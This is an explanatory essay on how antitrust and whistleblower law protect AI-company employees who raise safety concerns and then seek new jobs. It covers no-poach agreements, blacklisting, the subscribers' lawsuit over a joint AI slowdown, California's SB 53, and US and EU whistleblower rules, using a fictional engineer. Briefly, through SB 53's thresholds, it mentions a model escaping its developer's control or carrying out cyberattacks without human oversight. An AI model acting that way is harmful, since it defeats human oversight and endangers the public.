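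The letter with nearly 900 signatures is better evidence that companies tolerate dissent, because the signatories were telling their own leaders what to refuse. Google faced a similar protest in 2018 over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone images, and decided not to renew its work on the project. Even so, Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, concluded that she had to resign over the Pentagon deal.

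Companies have reacted much more harshly to disruption. Google fired about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud-computing contract with Israel. Microsoft fired Aboussad, a software engineer who worked on AI, after she interrupted a speech at its fiftieth-anniversary event. An employer can object to these methods regardless of its view of the cause.

The dismissals at OpenAI also suggest that working with outside safety groups may be riskier for employees than signing a mass letter. Wang, Korbak and Balesni say in their letter that Wang coined the term "pacing" for a slowdown that lets safety catch up. OpenAI fired her about two months after more than a thousand people had signed a letter built on that idea, but she has not publicly blamed the earlier letter for her dismissal. All three believe that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety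 groups are at risk. An auditor's contact inside the company can cause it far more specific trouble than one of 1,100 signatories can.

### Those who say nothing

Much of the fear AI employees describe is of treatment milder than dismissal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed current and former employees of frontier AI companies about how they would report a problem. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures. Others doubted that reporting would achieve anything.

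The organisation quotes only a few people and doesn't say how many it interviewed. Unhappy employees are also probably more willing to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers. The interviews are good evidence that the fear exists, but not of how common it is. The same caution applies to the October letter from the three former OpenAI employees, which says that communications about their firing have left colleagues "afraid to speak".

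Subtle consequences could include a duller project, a weaker performance review or a lukewarm reference. Only the reference would directly affect the person's chances elsewhere. A manager could hesitate when a recruiter asks about Lindqvist without having agreed with anyone to keep her from being hired, and she would probably never hear about the call.

Because so many people may stay silent, the visible cases are a poor guide to the risk of speaking out. Suppose 100 employees see something that worries them. Ten go public, and three have worse careers as a result, so the risk looks like 30 per cent. If the other 90 kept quiet because they were junior, on a visa or short of savings, speaking out might have harmed 60 per cent of them, and the average risk for all 100 would be 57 per cent. The visible cases could also overstate the risk, because the ten who went public may have had the most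 damaging things to say and been treated worse than the other 90 would have been.

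## What does antitrust law forbid, and what must be proved?

US antitrust law forbids employers to agree not to hire a particular person, but each may independently decide to reject that person. An engineer rejected by four employers therefore has no antitrust case unless she can prove that they agreed not to hire her. Even then, she must show that the agreement kept her from getting a job, and possibly that it also harmed competition for other workers.

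### When a no-poach agreement is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would ban many ordinary contracts, because a baker who promises all his bread to one restaurant can't sell it to another. Courts therefore apply it only to unreasonable restraints. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The person suing normally has to define the market and show that the companies have power in it and that their agreement harmed competition there. Proving all this can take years and a team of economists.

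Under the per se rule, the person suing can skip all of that, and the companies can't argue that their agreement did no harm or had a good purpose. Courts reserve the rule for agreements that almost always harm competition, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers. A plain no-poach agreement looks much like dividing up customers, except that the companies divide up workers, with each keeping its own. Lawyers call such an agreement "naked" if its only purpose is to stop the companies from competing.

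A no-poach agreement can escape the per se rule if it is "ancillary", meaning a reasonably necessary part of a legitimate collaboration. The leading appeal case is *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). Both companies supplied travelling nurses to hospitals. When AMN couldn't fill all of a hospital's vacancies, it passed some to Aya, which promised not to recruit AMN's staff. Aya later recruited them anyway, AMN ended the arrangement, and Aya sued.

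The federal appeals court that covers California ruled for AMN. It reasoned that AMN needed some protection before it could safely share work with a competitor, so the promise helped the two companies supply more nurses. The judges applied the rule of reason and found that Aya had not shown any harm to competition. AMN did not have to prove that a narrower promise wouldn't have worked.

By that reasoning, a cloud company and an AI company with 50 engineers on a joint chip project could probably promise not to recruit each other's project engineers. A promise covering every employee at both companies would be harder to defend. A promise never to hire Nora Lindqvist, the fictional engineer who told a newspaper about skipped safety tests, would not help the chip project.

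The companies can't rely on the exception just because the promise appears in a legitimate contract. In *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), the appeals court in Chicago revived a case about restaurants that had promised not to hire each other's workers, and treated the exception as a defence that McDonald's would have to prove. According to the law firm WSGR, Burger King faces a trial in 2027 over a similar promise, which barred its restaurants from hiring each other's workers for six months after they left. Like a blacklist, such a rule also affects people who have already resigned.

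The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidelines of January 2025 treat no-poach agreements as potential crimes. The FTC's two Republican members voted against the guidelines and dismissed them as the views of an outgoing administration. One of the two, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman that month. But in February 2025 he set up a task force whose priorities included no-poach and no-hire agreements, and WSGR found a year after the guidelines came out that neither agency had formally withdrawn them. The guidelines don't bind judges, so Lindqvist could not win a case by citing them.

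### Few convictions

In 2016 the Justice Department adopted a policy of treating naked no-poach and wage-fixing agreements as crimes, and it brought the first charges in late 2020. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years under the Sherman Act, but most of the prosecutions failed.

| Defendants | Workers affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neeraj Jindal and a colleague | Physical therapists in Texas | A jury acquitted both of fixing pay in April 2022, but convicted Jindal of obstructing the investigation |
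| DaVita, a dialysis company, and its former chief executive | Employees of DaVita and other health companies | A jury acquitted both in April 2022 |
| VDA OC, a staffing company | School nurses in Las Vegas | It pleaded guilty in October 2022 |
| Four home-care managers | Care workers in Maine | A jury acquitted all four in March 2023 |
| Six aerospace managers | Engineers at suppliers to Pratt & Whitney, a maker of jet engines | The judge acquitted all six in April 2023, before the jury could decide |
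| Surgical Care Affiliates | Senior health-care staff | The department dropped the case in November 2023 |
| Eduardo Lopez | Home-care nurses in Las Vegas | A jury convicted him in April 2025 |

Judges agreed that a no-poach agreement could be a crime, but they made the crime hard to prove. In the DaVita case, the judge told jurors that they could convict only if the companies had meant to end meaningful competition for the workers, and that a promise not to recruit wasn't enough. In the aerospace case, the judge found that the suppliers had allowed so many exceptions, and hired so many of each other's engineers, that nobody could reasonably say they had divided up the market.

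A prosecutor who charged the Silicon Valley companies today might therefore lose, because an Apple engineer could usually still apply to Google. A case over a blacklist of one person would be even weaker, because rivals who refuse to hire Lindqvist may still compete for everyone else. Prosecutors could charge the blacklist as a boycott instead, but the department has mostly reserved criminal charges for price-fixing, bid-rigging and market division.

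Lopez, a former executive of a home-care staffing agency, was the first defendant in these cases to be convicted by a jury of the antitrust charge itself. According to WSGR, he led a three-year conspiracy to hold down nurses' pay, and hid the criminal investigation from the buyer when he sold his company. Prosecutors had his messages about a "mutual agreement" with competitors on hourly rates. He was sentenced to 40 months in custody and fined $550,000. The verdict shows that jurors will convict on evidence that explicit, but the case concerned pay. As of January 2026, federal prosecutors had not won a trial over a no-poach agreement.

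After the sentence, the head of the department's antitrust division promised to prosecute similar conduct "zealously". That promise may no longer mean much, because Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Stanley Woodward, a more senior official, quietly took direct control of the division in mid-2026.

### Europe's first labour cartel fine

European regulators have had more success. In June 2025 the European Commission fined two food delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, a total of €329 million for agreeing not to poach each other's employees, exchanging confidential commercial information and dividing up countries between them. The fine covered all three practices, so it doesn't show how much the Commission would fine companies for a no-poach agreement alone.

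The European Commission's decision against Delivery Hero and Glovo was its first finding of a cartel in a labour market, and its first that a minority stake in a competitor had helped a cartel to operate. Delivery Hero owned part of Glovo and used that stake to influence it. The decision is relevant to Google and Anthropic because Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it for staff, though there is no evidence that Google has used its stake in this way.

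National authorities have also acted. WSGR reports that Slovakia sanctioned a trade association for a code of ethics that forbade members to poach each other's employees. An AI industry body could write a similar rule into a code of conduct without thinking of it as a cartel.

European law may become more lenient. As under the per se rule, regulators there don't have to prove the effects of an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. But in 2025 an adviser to the EU's highest court argued that an agreement among Portuguese football clubs not to poach players during the pandemic could fall outside that rule if the clubs' financial troubles justified it. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court.

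### The sailor and the football player

No-poach cases usually concern a whole workforce. Two much older US Supreme Court decisions are more useful to someone employers have singled out.

In *Anderson v. Shipowners' Association* (1926), the Supreme Court held that shipowners could be illegally restraining trade when they gave up their freedom to choose their own crews and let associations control hiring. Two associations of shipowners controlled nearly all the American merchant ships on the Pacific coast in the 1920s. They fixed wages and required sailors to register, take a number and wait their turn, so a ship's officer could not freely choose whom to hire. A sailor named Anderson sued for himself and his fellow union members. The lower courts dismissed his case, but the Supreme Court reinstated it.

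Bill Radovich's case came closer to a blacklist in the narrow sense than *Anderson*, where the system covered every sailor. He played football for Detroit and asked to move to Los Angeles in 1946 because his father was ill. The club refused, so he joined a team in a rival league. Two years later, a San Francisco club offered him a job as player and coach. According to Radovich, the National Football League (NFL) then told the club that he was blacklisted and threatened severe penalties if the club signed him. The club withdrew its offer.

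The lower courts dismissed Radovich's case because baseball was exempt from antitrust law and they assumed that football was too. In *Radovich v. National Football League* (1957), the Supreme Court disagreed and let him sue. It also rejected the league's argument that he had to show a separate injury to the public.

Both decisions established only that the conduct the worker alleged would break the law, not that it had happened. Unlike most rejected applicants, Radovich also had a club that wanted him and could explain that it changed its mind after a warning from the league. Without that explanation, he would have known only that nobody hired him.

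### One person, or a market?

For a while the Supreme Court treated group boycotts as illegal per se even when they hurt just one small business. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a San Francisco appliance shop said a department store next door had persuaded suppliers to stop selling to it. The defendants replied that customers could buy the same appliances at hundreds of other shops, but the Court held that this was no defence.

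Later decisions made the rule much narrower. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a member. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. A year later, it said the rule applied mainly to powerful companies that cut a competitor off from suppliers or customers. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), it added that at least some of the companies in the agreement must compete with each other.

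Frontier AI companies compete with each other for staff, and together they control most of the jobs Lindqvist could do, but she isn't their competitor. A judge could treat an agreement not to hire her as a naked restraint on hiring and apply the per se rule, or decide that it falls outside the modern boycott rule and apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court has not applied its newer limits on the boycott rule to a blacklisted worker, so nobody can be sure which approach a judge would choose.

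The choice could decide the case, because under the rule of reason she would have to show harm to competition in the market, and she is only one of the 20,900 researchers and engineers in Zeki's count. Her best argument might be that employers also compete on working conditions, including how freely staff can raise concerns. If every company knows that the others will refuse to hire its critics, none has to offer that freedom to keep its staff. This would harm competition for thousands of workers, but the argument is untested and she would have trouble measuring the harm.

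The companies might say they were protecting themselves from leaks. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold cheap copies of their designs. The Court held that even if copying was unlawful, the designers could not combine to punish it themselves. By that reasoning, OpenAI could sue an employee who stole its secrets, but couldn't organise a boycott of that employee.

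A federal court was more lenient in *Molinas v. National Basketball Association* (1961). The league had suspended Jack Molinas for betting on his own team's games and later refused to let him back. The judge accepted that a sports league needs rules against gambling. AI companies would find this defence harder to use, because OpenAI and Anthropic can each sell a chatbot alone, while basketball teams have to cooperate to stage a game.

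### Connecting four rejections

Suppose all four rivals reject Lindqvist within a month, and she sues, claiming they must have agreed to shut her out. The judge will probably dismiss the case before she sees any of their messages.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the large regional telephone companies, inferring an agreement from the fact that each had stayed out of the others' territories. The Supreme Court ruled that this parallel conduct was not enough, because each company had an obvious reason of its own to stay in its territory. A complaint must include enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and until it does, the companies being sued usually don't have to hand over their files.

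A little arithmetic shows why four rejections can mean so little. Suppose that before hearing about them, someone would have put the chance of an agreement at 5 per cent. With an agreement, all four companies are certain to reject her. Without one, if each has a 90 per cent chance of rejecting a known critic, all four do so about 66 per cent of the time. The chance of an agreement after the rejections is then

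0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.66) ≈ 0.07, or 7 per cent.

Suppose instead that her skills are so rare that each company, deciding alone, would have only a 20 per cent chance of rejecting her. Four independent rejections would then happen less than once in 600 times, and the same formula gives a 97 per cent chance of an agreement. That figure is too high for real companies, because they react to the same news and so their decisions aren't fully independent. Judges don't calculate like this, but they do look for evidence that a company acted against its own interests.

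So it would help Lindqvist to show that the companies wanted to hire her. She might have passed their technical interviews, or two of them might have made her offers and withdrawn them in the same week. It would also help if a company then left the job empty for months. Evidence of contact between the companies would help more, such as a call between executives the day before an offer was withdrawn, or a recruiter's message that she was "off limits".

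But contact doesn't prove agreement either. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a manufacturer had cut off a discount dealer after other dealers complained. The Supreme Court held that a termination following complaints was not enough to prove an agreement, because the manufacturer might have decided on its own. Likewise, if Lindqvist's old manager warns a rival about her and the rival rejects her, the rival may have believed the warning and made its own decision.

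Her case would be stronger if her old employer had asked all four companies not to hire her in a single letter that named them all as recipients. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter like this about ticket prices, and they largely did what it asked. The Supreme Court allowed the lower court to infer that the distributors had agreed, although nobody produced a reply accepting the proposal.

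Lindqvist also has four years to sue for damages, which could easily pass before a secret agreement becomes public. WSGR reports that a federal appeals court revived an otherwise late claim by naval engineers who alleged a secret, unwritten no-poach agreement. The court accepted that such an agreement could amount to fraudulent concealment. That would help Lindqvist if she discovered a blacklist five years later, but she would still need facts to support her allegation.

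Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a candidate has no claim under it if each company decided alone not to hire her. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court has recognised a company's general right to choose whom it deals with. Section 2 limits what a monopolist can do alone, but none of the AI companies is close to being her only possible employer. An independent refusal to hire her therefore does not violate antitrust law, though it may be unfair or break other laws.

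### What the agreement cost her

Federal law lets people sue if an antitrust violation has injured them in their "business or property". They can recover three times their losses, plus lawyers' fees, but nothing for distress. Courts have accepted that losing a chance of work is such an injury. In *Eichorn v. AT&T* (2001), a federal appeals court let employees of a company that AT&T had sold challenge AT&T's promise not to hire them for about eight months, but they lost because the court found the promise a reasonable part of the sale.

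Lindqvist must prove that the agreement caused her injury, which may be hard. If each of the four companies had a 90 per cent chance of rejecting her anyway, she had only a 34 per cent chance of getting a job from at least one of them without any agreement. She could prove the agreement beyond doubt and still lose, because she would more likely than not have stayed unemployed without it. Facts that would help her prove the agreement, such as a withdrawn offer, would also help her prove that it caused her injury.

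If a blacklisted worker wins her case, the court subtracts what she earned elsewhere from what she would have been paid, then triples the difference. Suppose an AI company would have paid her $500,000 a year, and she instead spent two years at a university earning $150,000 a year. Her loss is $700,000, which the court triples to $2.1 million. She could also ask for an order ending the blacklist, which might be worth more to her but would not guarantee her a job.

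### The dispute over slowing down together

The lawsuit that four AI subscribers filed in September 2026 concerns a different kind of cooperation. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. Six days later the subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

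The evidence is very different from what Lindqvist would need. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

Amodei had written in an essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers say this sequence shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead.

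A company can agree with a rival's essay without promising to slow down, and it may ask for a waiver only because its lawyers are careful. Lehane's statement is more useful to the subscribers because it describes joint work, though companies can work together on safety without delaying any product. The subscribers don't claim that the safety worries are fake, and they might not need to under the per se rule.

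Felstead explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, and that a joint pause has exactly this form. Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

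A company can pause alone without breaking Section 1, but Felstead argues this would achieve little if its rivals carried on. An effective pause needs firm commitments, a way to check them and consequences for breaking them, and these would also prove that an agreement exists. Companies might therefore avoid even useful cooperation for fear of years in court and triple damages, which is the best argument for some kind of exemption.

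Law360 reports that the Trump administration criticized the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out. Ferguson had expressed a similar personal opinion at Georgetown University three days after Amodei's essay. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at once. In his view, the regulations would protect existing companies from challengers, and the exemption would let them stop competing with each other.

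Some critics of the AI industry agree with him. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose structured safety talks instead. Congress has been more receptive. Senators had tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill even before Amodei's essay, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

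In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an antitrust exemption for joint safety work but wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a proposed plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

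Guidance seems the better first step for sharing test results or safety methods, because the agencies can change it as they learn. It would reassure companies less about a joint pause, because a business review letter states only what the Justice Department intends to do and would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

### Would an exemption cover hiring?

A waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" would probably not protect a blacklist, but a broad exemption for anything that slows AI development might. Building a new model takes researchers as well as chips, so companies could agree to limit how many researchers each employs, or to stop recruiting from each other, and describe this as a safety measure. Such an agreement might improve safety, but it would also hold down researchers' pay, as the Silicon Valley agreements did.

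A broad exemption could also cover a blacklist. The companies might agree not to hire anyone who had disclosed confidential safety information, arguing that rivals can't talk frankly if their staff may repeat what they hear. That rule would apply to Lindqvist as well as to a spy.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies warn each other about a person who has tried to steal a model or sabotage its training. They can do this without agreeing on whom to hire. One company can report the facts to the police or its rivals, and each rival can decide for itself whether to hire the person. Nobody has explained why safety talks would require anything more, so an antitrust exemption should exclude agreements about recruitment, pay and individual workers.

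Congress has written limits like this before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared information about computer attacks, but stated that it did not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets. A similar sentence in an AI law would not hinder the companies if they have no plans to coordinate hiring.

An exemption could also hurt workers by limiting the evidence they can use. In 2002 young doctors sued over the national programme that matches them with hospitals, saying it held down their pay. Two years later Congress exempted the programme. The law did not protect hospitals that agreed on what to pay, but it barred the doctors from using their hospitals' participation in the programme as evidence in a federal antitrust case. If an AI exemption treated safety meetings the same way, a blacklist that executives arranged at one of them would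 still be illegal, but Lindqvist might not be able to use the minutes to prove it.

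## Which laws protect a whistleblower who is looking for a new job?

A worker can win a whistleblower case without proving an agreement between companies, but most whistleblower laws bind only the employer whose conduct the worker reported. Another company that hears about the report and decides not to hire the worker usually does not break these laws, except perhaps in California and the European Union.

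Suppose Nora Lindqvist, the invented engineer, works at a company whose tests show that users can get its new model to help them shut down a hospital's computers. The company releases the model anyway. Assume that no American law forbids this and that the company never promised to hold such a model back. Lindqvist tells her manager, then her state's attorney general, and resigns when nothing changes. Three rival companies hear about her report, and each independently rejects her because of it.

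Her legal protection depends on whom she told. Neither the whistleblower laws of California and New York nor the bill now before Congress would have protected her if she had gone to a newspaper.

### California's rule for applicants

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of a law or regulation. It also covers reports she made "in any former employment", according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. If a rival hired a whistleblower and then fired her over such a report, she could sue the rival. But this clause protects "an employee", so it doesn't cover a rejected applicant.

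California's judge-made law doesn't help applicants either. Mondaq's *Williams v. Sacramento River Cats Baseball Club, LLC* summarises a 2019 case in which a man said a baseball club had refused to hire him because of his race. The appeal court held that only an employee could bring such a claim under judge-made law, so an applicant had to rely on a statute.

Two sections of California's Labor Code, read together, seem to bar a company from rejecting an applicant because she reported a crime at her last employer. If a company refuses to hire someone because of certain protected conduct, section 98.6 entitles her to the job and lost wages from "the prospective employer." That conduct includes everything covered by the chapter that contains section 1102.5, the whistleblower section. A company would probably argue that section 1102.5 mentions only employees, and a court might agree.

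An applicant has one year to file a complaint, according to the California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*. The law also presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report, but a senior researcher's job search could easily take longer.

The same chapter protects political activity, so section 98.6 may also help some dissenters who have no wrongdoing to report. Campaigning for a law to pause AI development is political activity, and a California company that rejected a researcher for it might have to hire her. This argument is less certain, because the chapter mainly forbids employers to control their own staff's political activity.

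Neither section helps Lindqvist. She reported a danger that broke no law, and she wasn't campaigning for anything.

### A greater danger, but less protection

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in September 2025, does protect some warnings about lawful dangers. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, limits this protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must reasonably believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to cause the harm in one of three ways:

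- giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Lindqvist's warning fails this test, even if 200 patients might die, because people would be directing the attack. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out this gap. Her warning could qualify if the model had instead helped users make a nerve agent, but she trains models and might not count as responsible for dealing with safety incidents. LawAI thinks that the law probably covers most staff whose work relates to safety, but that a court may have to decide.

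These provisions do not protect contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection.

Once an employee who qualifies shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the kind of case where this could matter. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and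 that her objections had nothing to do with the firing.

A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The employee can recover her lawyers' fees. But the state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which LawAI calls meagre for companies with revenues above $500 million.

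None of these protections seem to bind a rival employer. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against an employee for reporting that "the frontier developer's activities" are dangerous, and the phrase most naturally refers to that developer's own activities. Section 98.6 doesn't cover these reports either, because it lists Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, while SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a new Chapter 5.1.

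SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. An engineer who reports that her employer missed this deadline has reported a violation of law, so section 98.6 may protect her when she applies to a rival. A colleague who warns that a model could help to kill thousands of people probably has no claim against the rival if their employer has broken no rule. This odd result looks like an accident of drafting.

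SB 53 narrows the gap indirectly by making more conduct illegal. A large developer must follow its published safety framework and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. If Lindqvist's employer had promised in its framework not to release such a model, she would have been reporting a violation, and the three rivals would have had to be much more careful.

### What may a former employer tell a recruiter?

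The law deals much better with a former employer that hurts an applicant's chances without help from its rivals. Under sections 1050 to 1054 of California's Labor Code, a former employer commits a crime if it uses a misrepresentation to prevent, or try to prevent, someone from getting a job. The worker can sue for triple damages and doesn't have to be a whistleblower.

The employer may still give a truthful reason for the worker's departure if a recruiter asks, but giving it unasked counts as evidence against the employer. If a recruiter asked, Lindqvist's old manager could say that she had resigned after a dispute about testing, but could not falsely say that she had stolen files.

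Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also covers some truthful warnings. It protects former employees and many independent contractors, and it defines retaliation to include actions that would harm a former employee's current or future employment. If Lindqvist worked in New York and her old employer phoned three rivals to punish her for the report, she could sue the employer even if everything it told them was true.

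Section 740 also covers what she reported, because a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it breaks a law. LawAI notes that a serious danger to one person can be enough, while California's threshold is more than 50 people. But the section applies to how an employer treats its own current or former staff, so it probably doesn't bind a rival that has only read her application.

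Federal whistleblower laws for particular industries have produced similar results. Grant Timmons, a truck driver, lost his job after raising safety concerns, and his former employer then apparently gave a negative reference to a prospective employer. In 2014 a US Labor Department appeals board upheld an award of damages against the former employer for blacklisting him, according to the law firm Proskauer.

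### How the federal bill defines an employer

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced in May 2025, would cover Lindqvist's warning wherever in the United States she worked. It would protect reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, and reports of illegal conduct or of security weaknesses that could let somebody steal an advanced model. It would also protect former employees, and it lists blacklisting as a form of retaliation.

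Only an "employer" can break the proposed law, and the bill defines an employer as someone "who pays any compensation to a covered individual" for their work. The three rivals have never paid Lindqvist anything. If "a covered individual" means the person who is suing, they aren't her employers, and the bill would let them reject her for any report she made. The ban on blacklisting would then apply only to her old company, for example if it warned the others about her.

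Lindqvist's lawyers could argue for a broader reading. The definition of an employer requires a company to pay *a* covered individual, not necessarily Lindqvist. Any employee is a covered individual, so every AI company with staff is an employer. Lindqvist is also a covered individual, as a former employee, and the bill forbids employers to discriminate against a covered individual "directly or indirectly" in the terms of her "employment or post-employment". On this reading, the rivals could be liable.

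Courts seem more likely to adopt the narrower reading. The bill doesn't mention refusing to hire, and its main remedies, reinstatement and double back pay, suit somebody who has lost a job better than somebody who never got one. A judge could still award "any other appropriate remedy", perhaps including a job. But if the sponsors want to cover rejected applicants, they should say so in the definition.

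Earlier rulings differ on whether whistleblower protections cover job applicants. According to the law firm Seyfarth, a federal appeals court held that an applicant who had reported violations of a wage law at her previous job could not sue the company that refused to hire her, because the law allowed claims only "by employees against their employers". In *Hasan v. Enercon Services* (2011), however, the Labor Department's appeals board revived a claim by a man who said a company had rejected him because of his earlier whistleblowing. The department's rules under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, also count applicants as employees.

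The Labor Department would be the first to hear complaints under the AI bill, so it could take the same approach. But since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

The bill's deadlines could also be too short for an applicant who learns a year later why a company rejected her. She would first have to complain to the department under an aviation law's procedure, which normally allows only 90 days from the violation. She could go to court only if the department hadn't decided her case within 180 days. The bill's longer deadline, up to six years from the violation or three from the time she should have known about it, would apply only at that stage.

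### Will Congress pass it, or override the states?

Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026, more than a year after its introduction. The only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected AI legislation that month concerned intimate images published without consent. In June Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, two of the bill's sponsors, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. If the original bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

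A second proposal, the Great American AI Act, would combine whistleblower protections with limits on state law. Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, released a draft in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That is much narrower than the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass the House.

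SB 53 would be the most vulnerable to federal preemption of the state laws discussed here, because it regulates AI developers and its own terms give way to federal law. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the draft would leave some state transparency laws in force, including a new one in Illinois. California's sections 98.6 and 1102.5 and New York's section 740 cover every industry, so a ban on state laws about AI development probably wouldn't affect them.

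In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress blocks it.

Congress might help whistleblowers more with a safety law than with a whistleblower law. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Senate negotiators were discussing whether to require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. If federal law prohibited releasing the hospital-attack model, section 1102.5 would cover Lindqvist's report, and section 98.6 might then protect her when she applied to rival companies in California.

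### Europe's ban on industry-wide blacklisting

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) deals with blacklisting more directly than any of the American laws. Article 19 requires member states to prohibit retaliation, including "blacklisting on the basis of a sector or industry-wide informal or formal agreement". The prohibition would therefore cover blacklisting based on an unwritten understanding among AI companies.

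Lindqvist's three rivals had no understanding with one another, so the directive's wording on blacklisting doesn't cover them. But blacklisting is only one example in a long list, and Article 19 covers "any form of retaliation". The directive defines retaliation as an act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and causes unjustified harm. It doesn't limit retaliation to acts by the current or former employer.

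A rival's lawyers would point to another definition, which limits a "work-related context" to the work through which a person obtained the information. Lindqvist obtained none of hers at the rivals, so courts could decide that the directive doesn't cover a company that independently rejects her. They would have more difficulty excluding a blacklist, because the directive names industry-wide blacklisting, which requires companies other than the former employer to take part.

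The directive's protection for job applicants is of limited help to Lindqvist because Article 4 covers applicants who learned about a breach during recruitment, such as a candidate who sees a falsified test result at an interview. She qualifies for protection because she was a worker when she reported.

If the directive covers the rivals, her case would be much easier than in the United States. She would only have to show that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court would then presume retaliation, and each company would have to prove it had good grounds for rejecting her.

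In Europe, her warning may also count as a report of illegal conduct. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to violations of that Act since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model that helps people attack hospitals could be a violation even if the release is lawful in California. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. But Koivula and Koch write in a guide for potential whistleblowers that it is unclear whether the directive protects people who report risks from a model that a company uses only internally.

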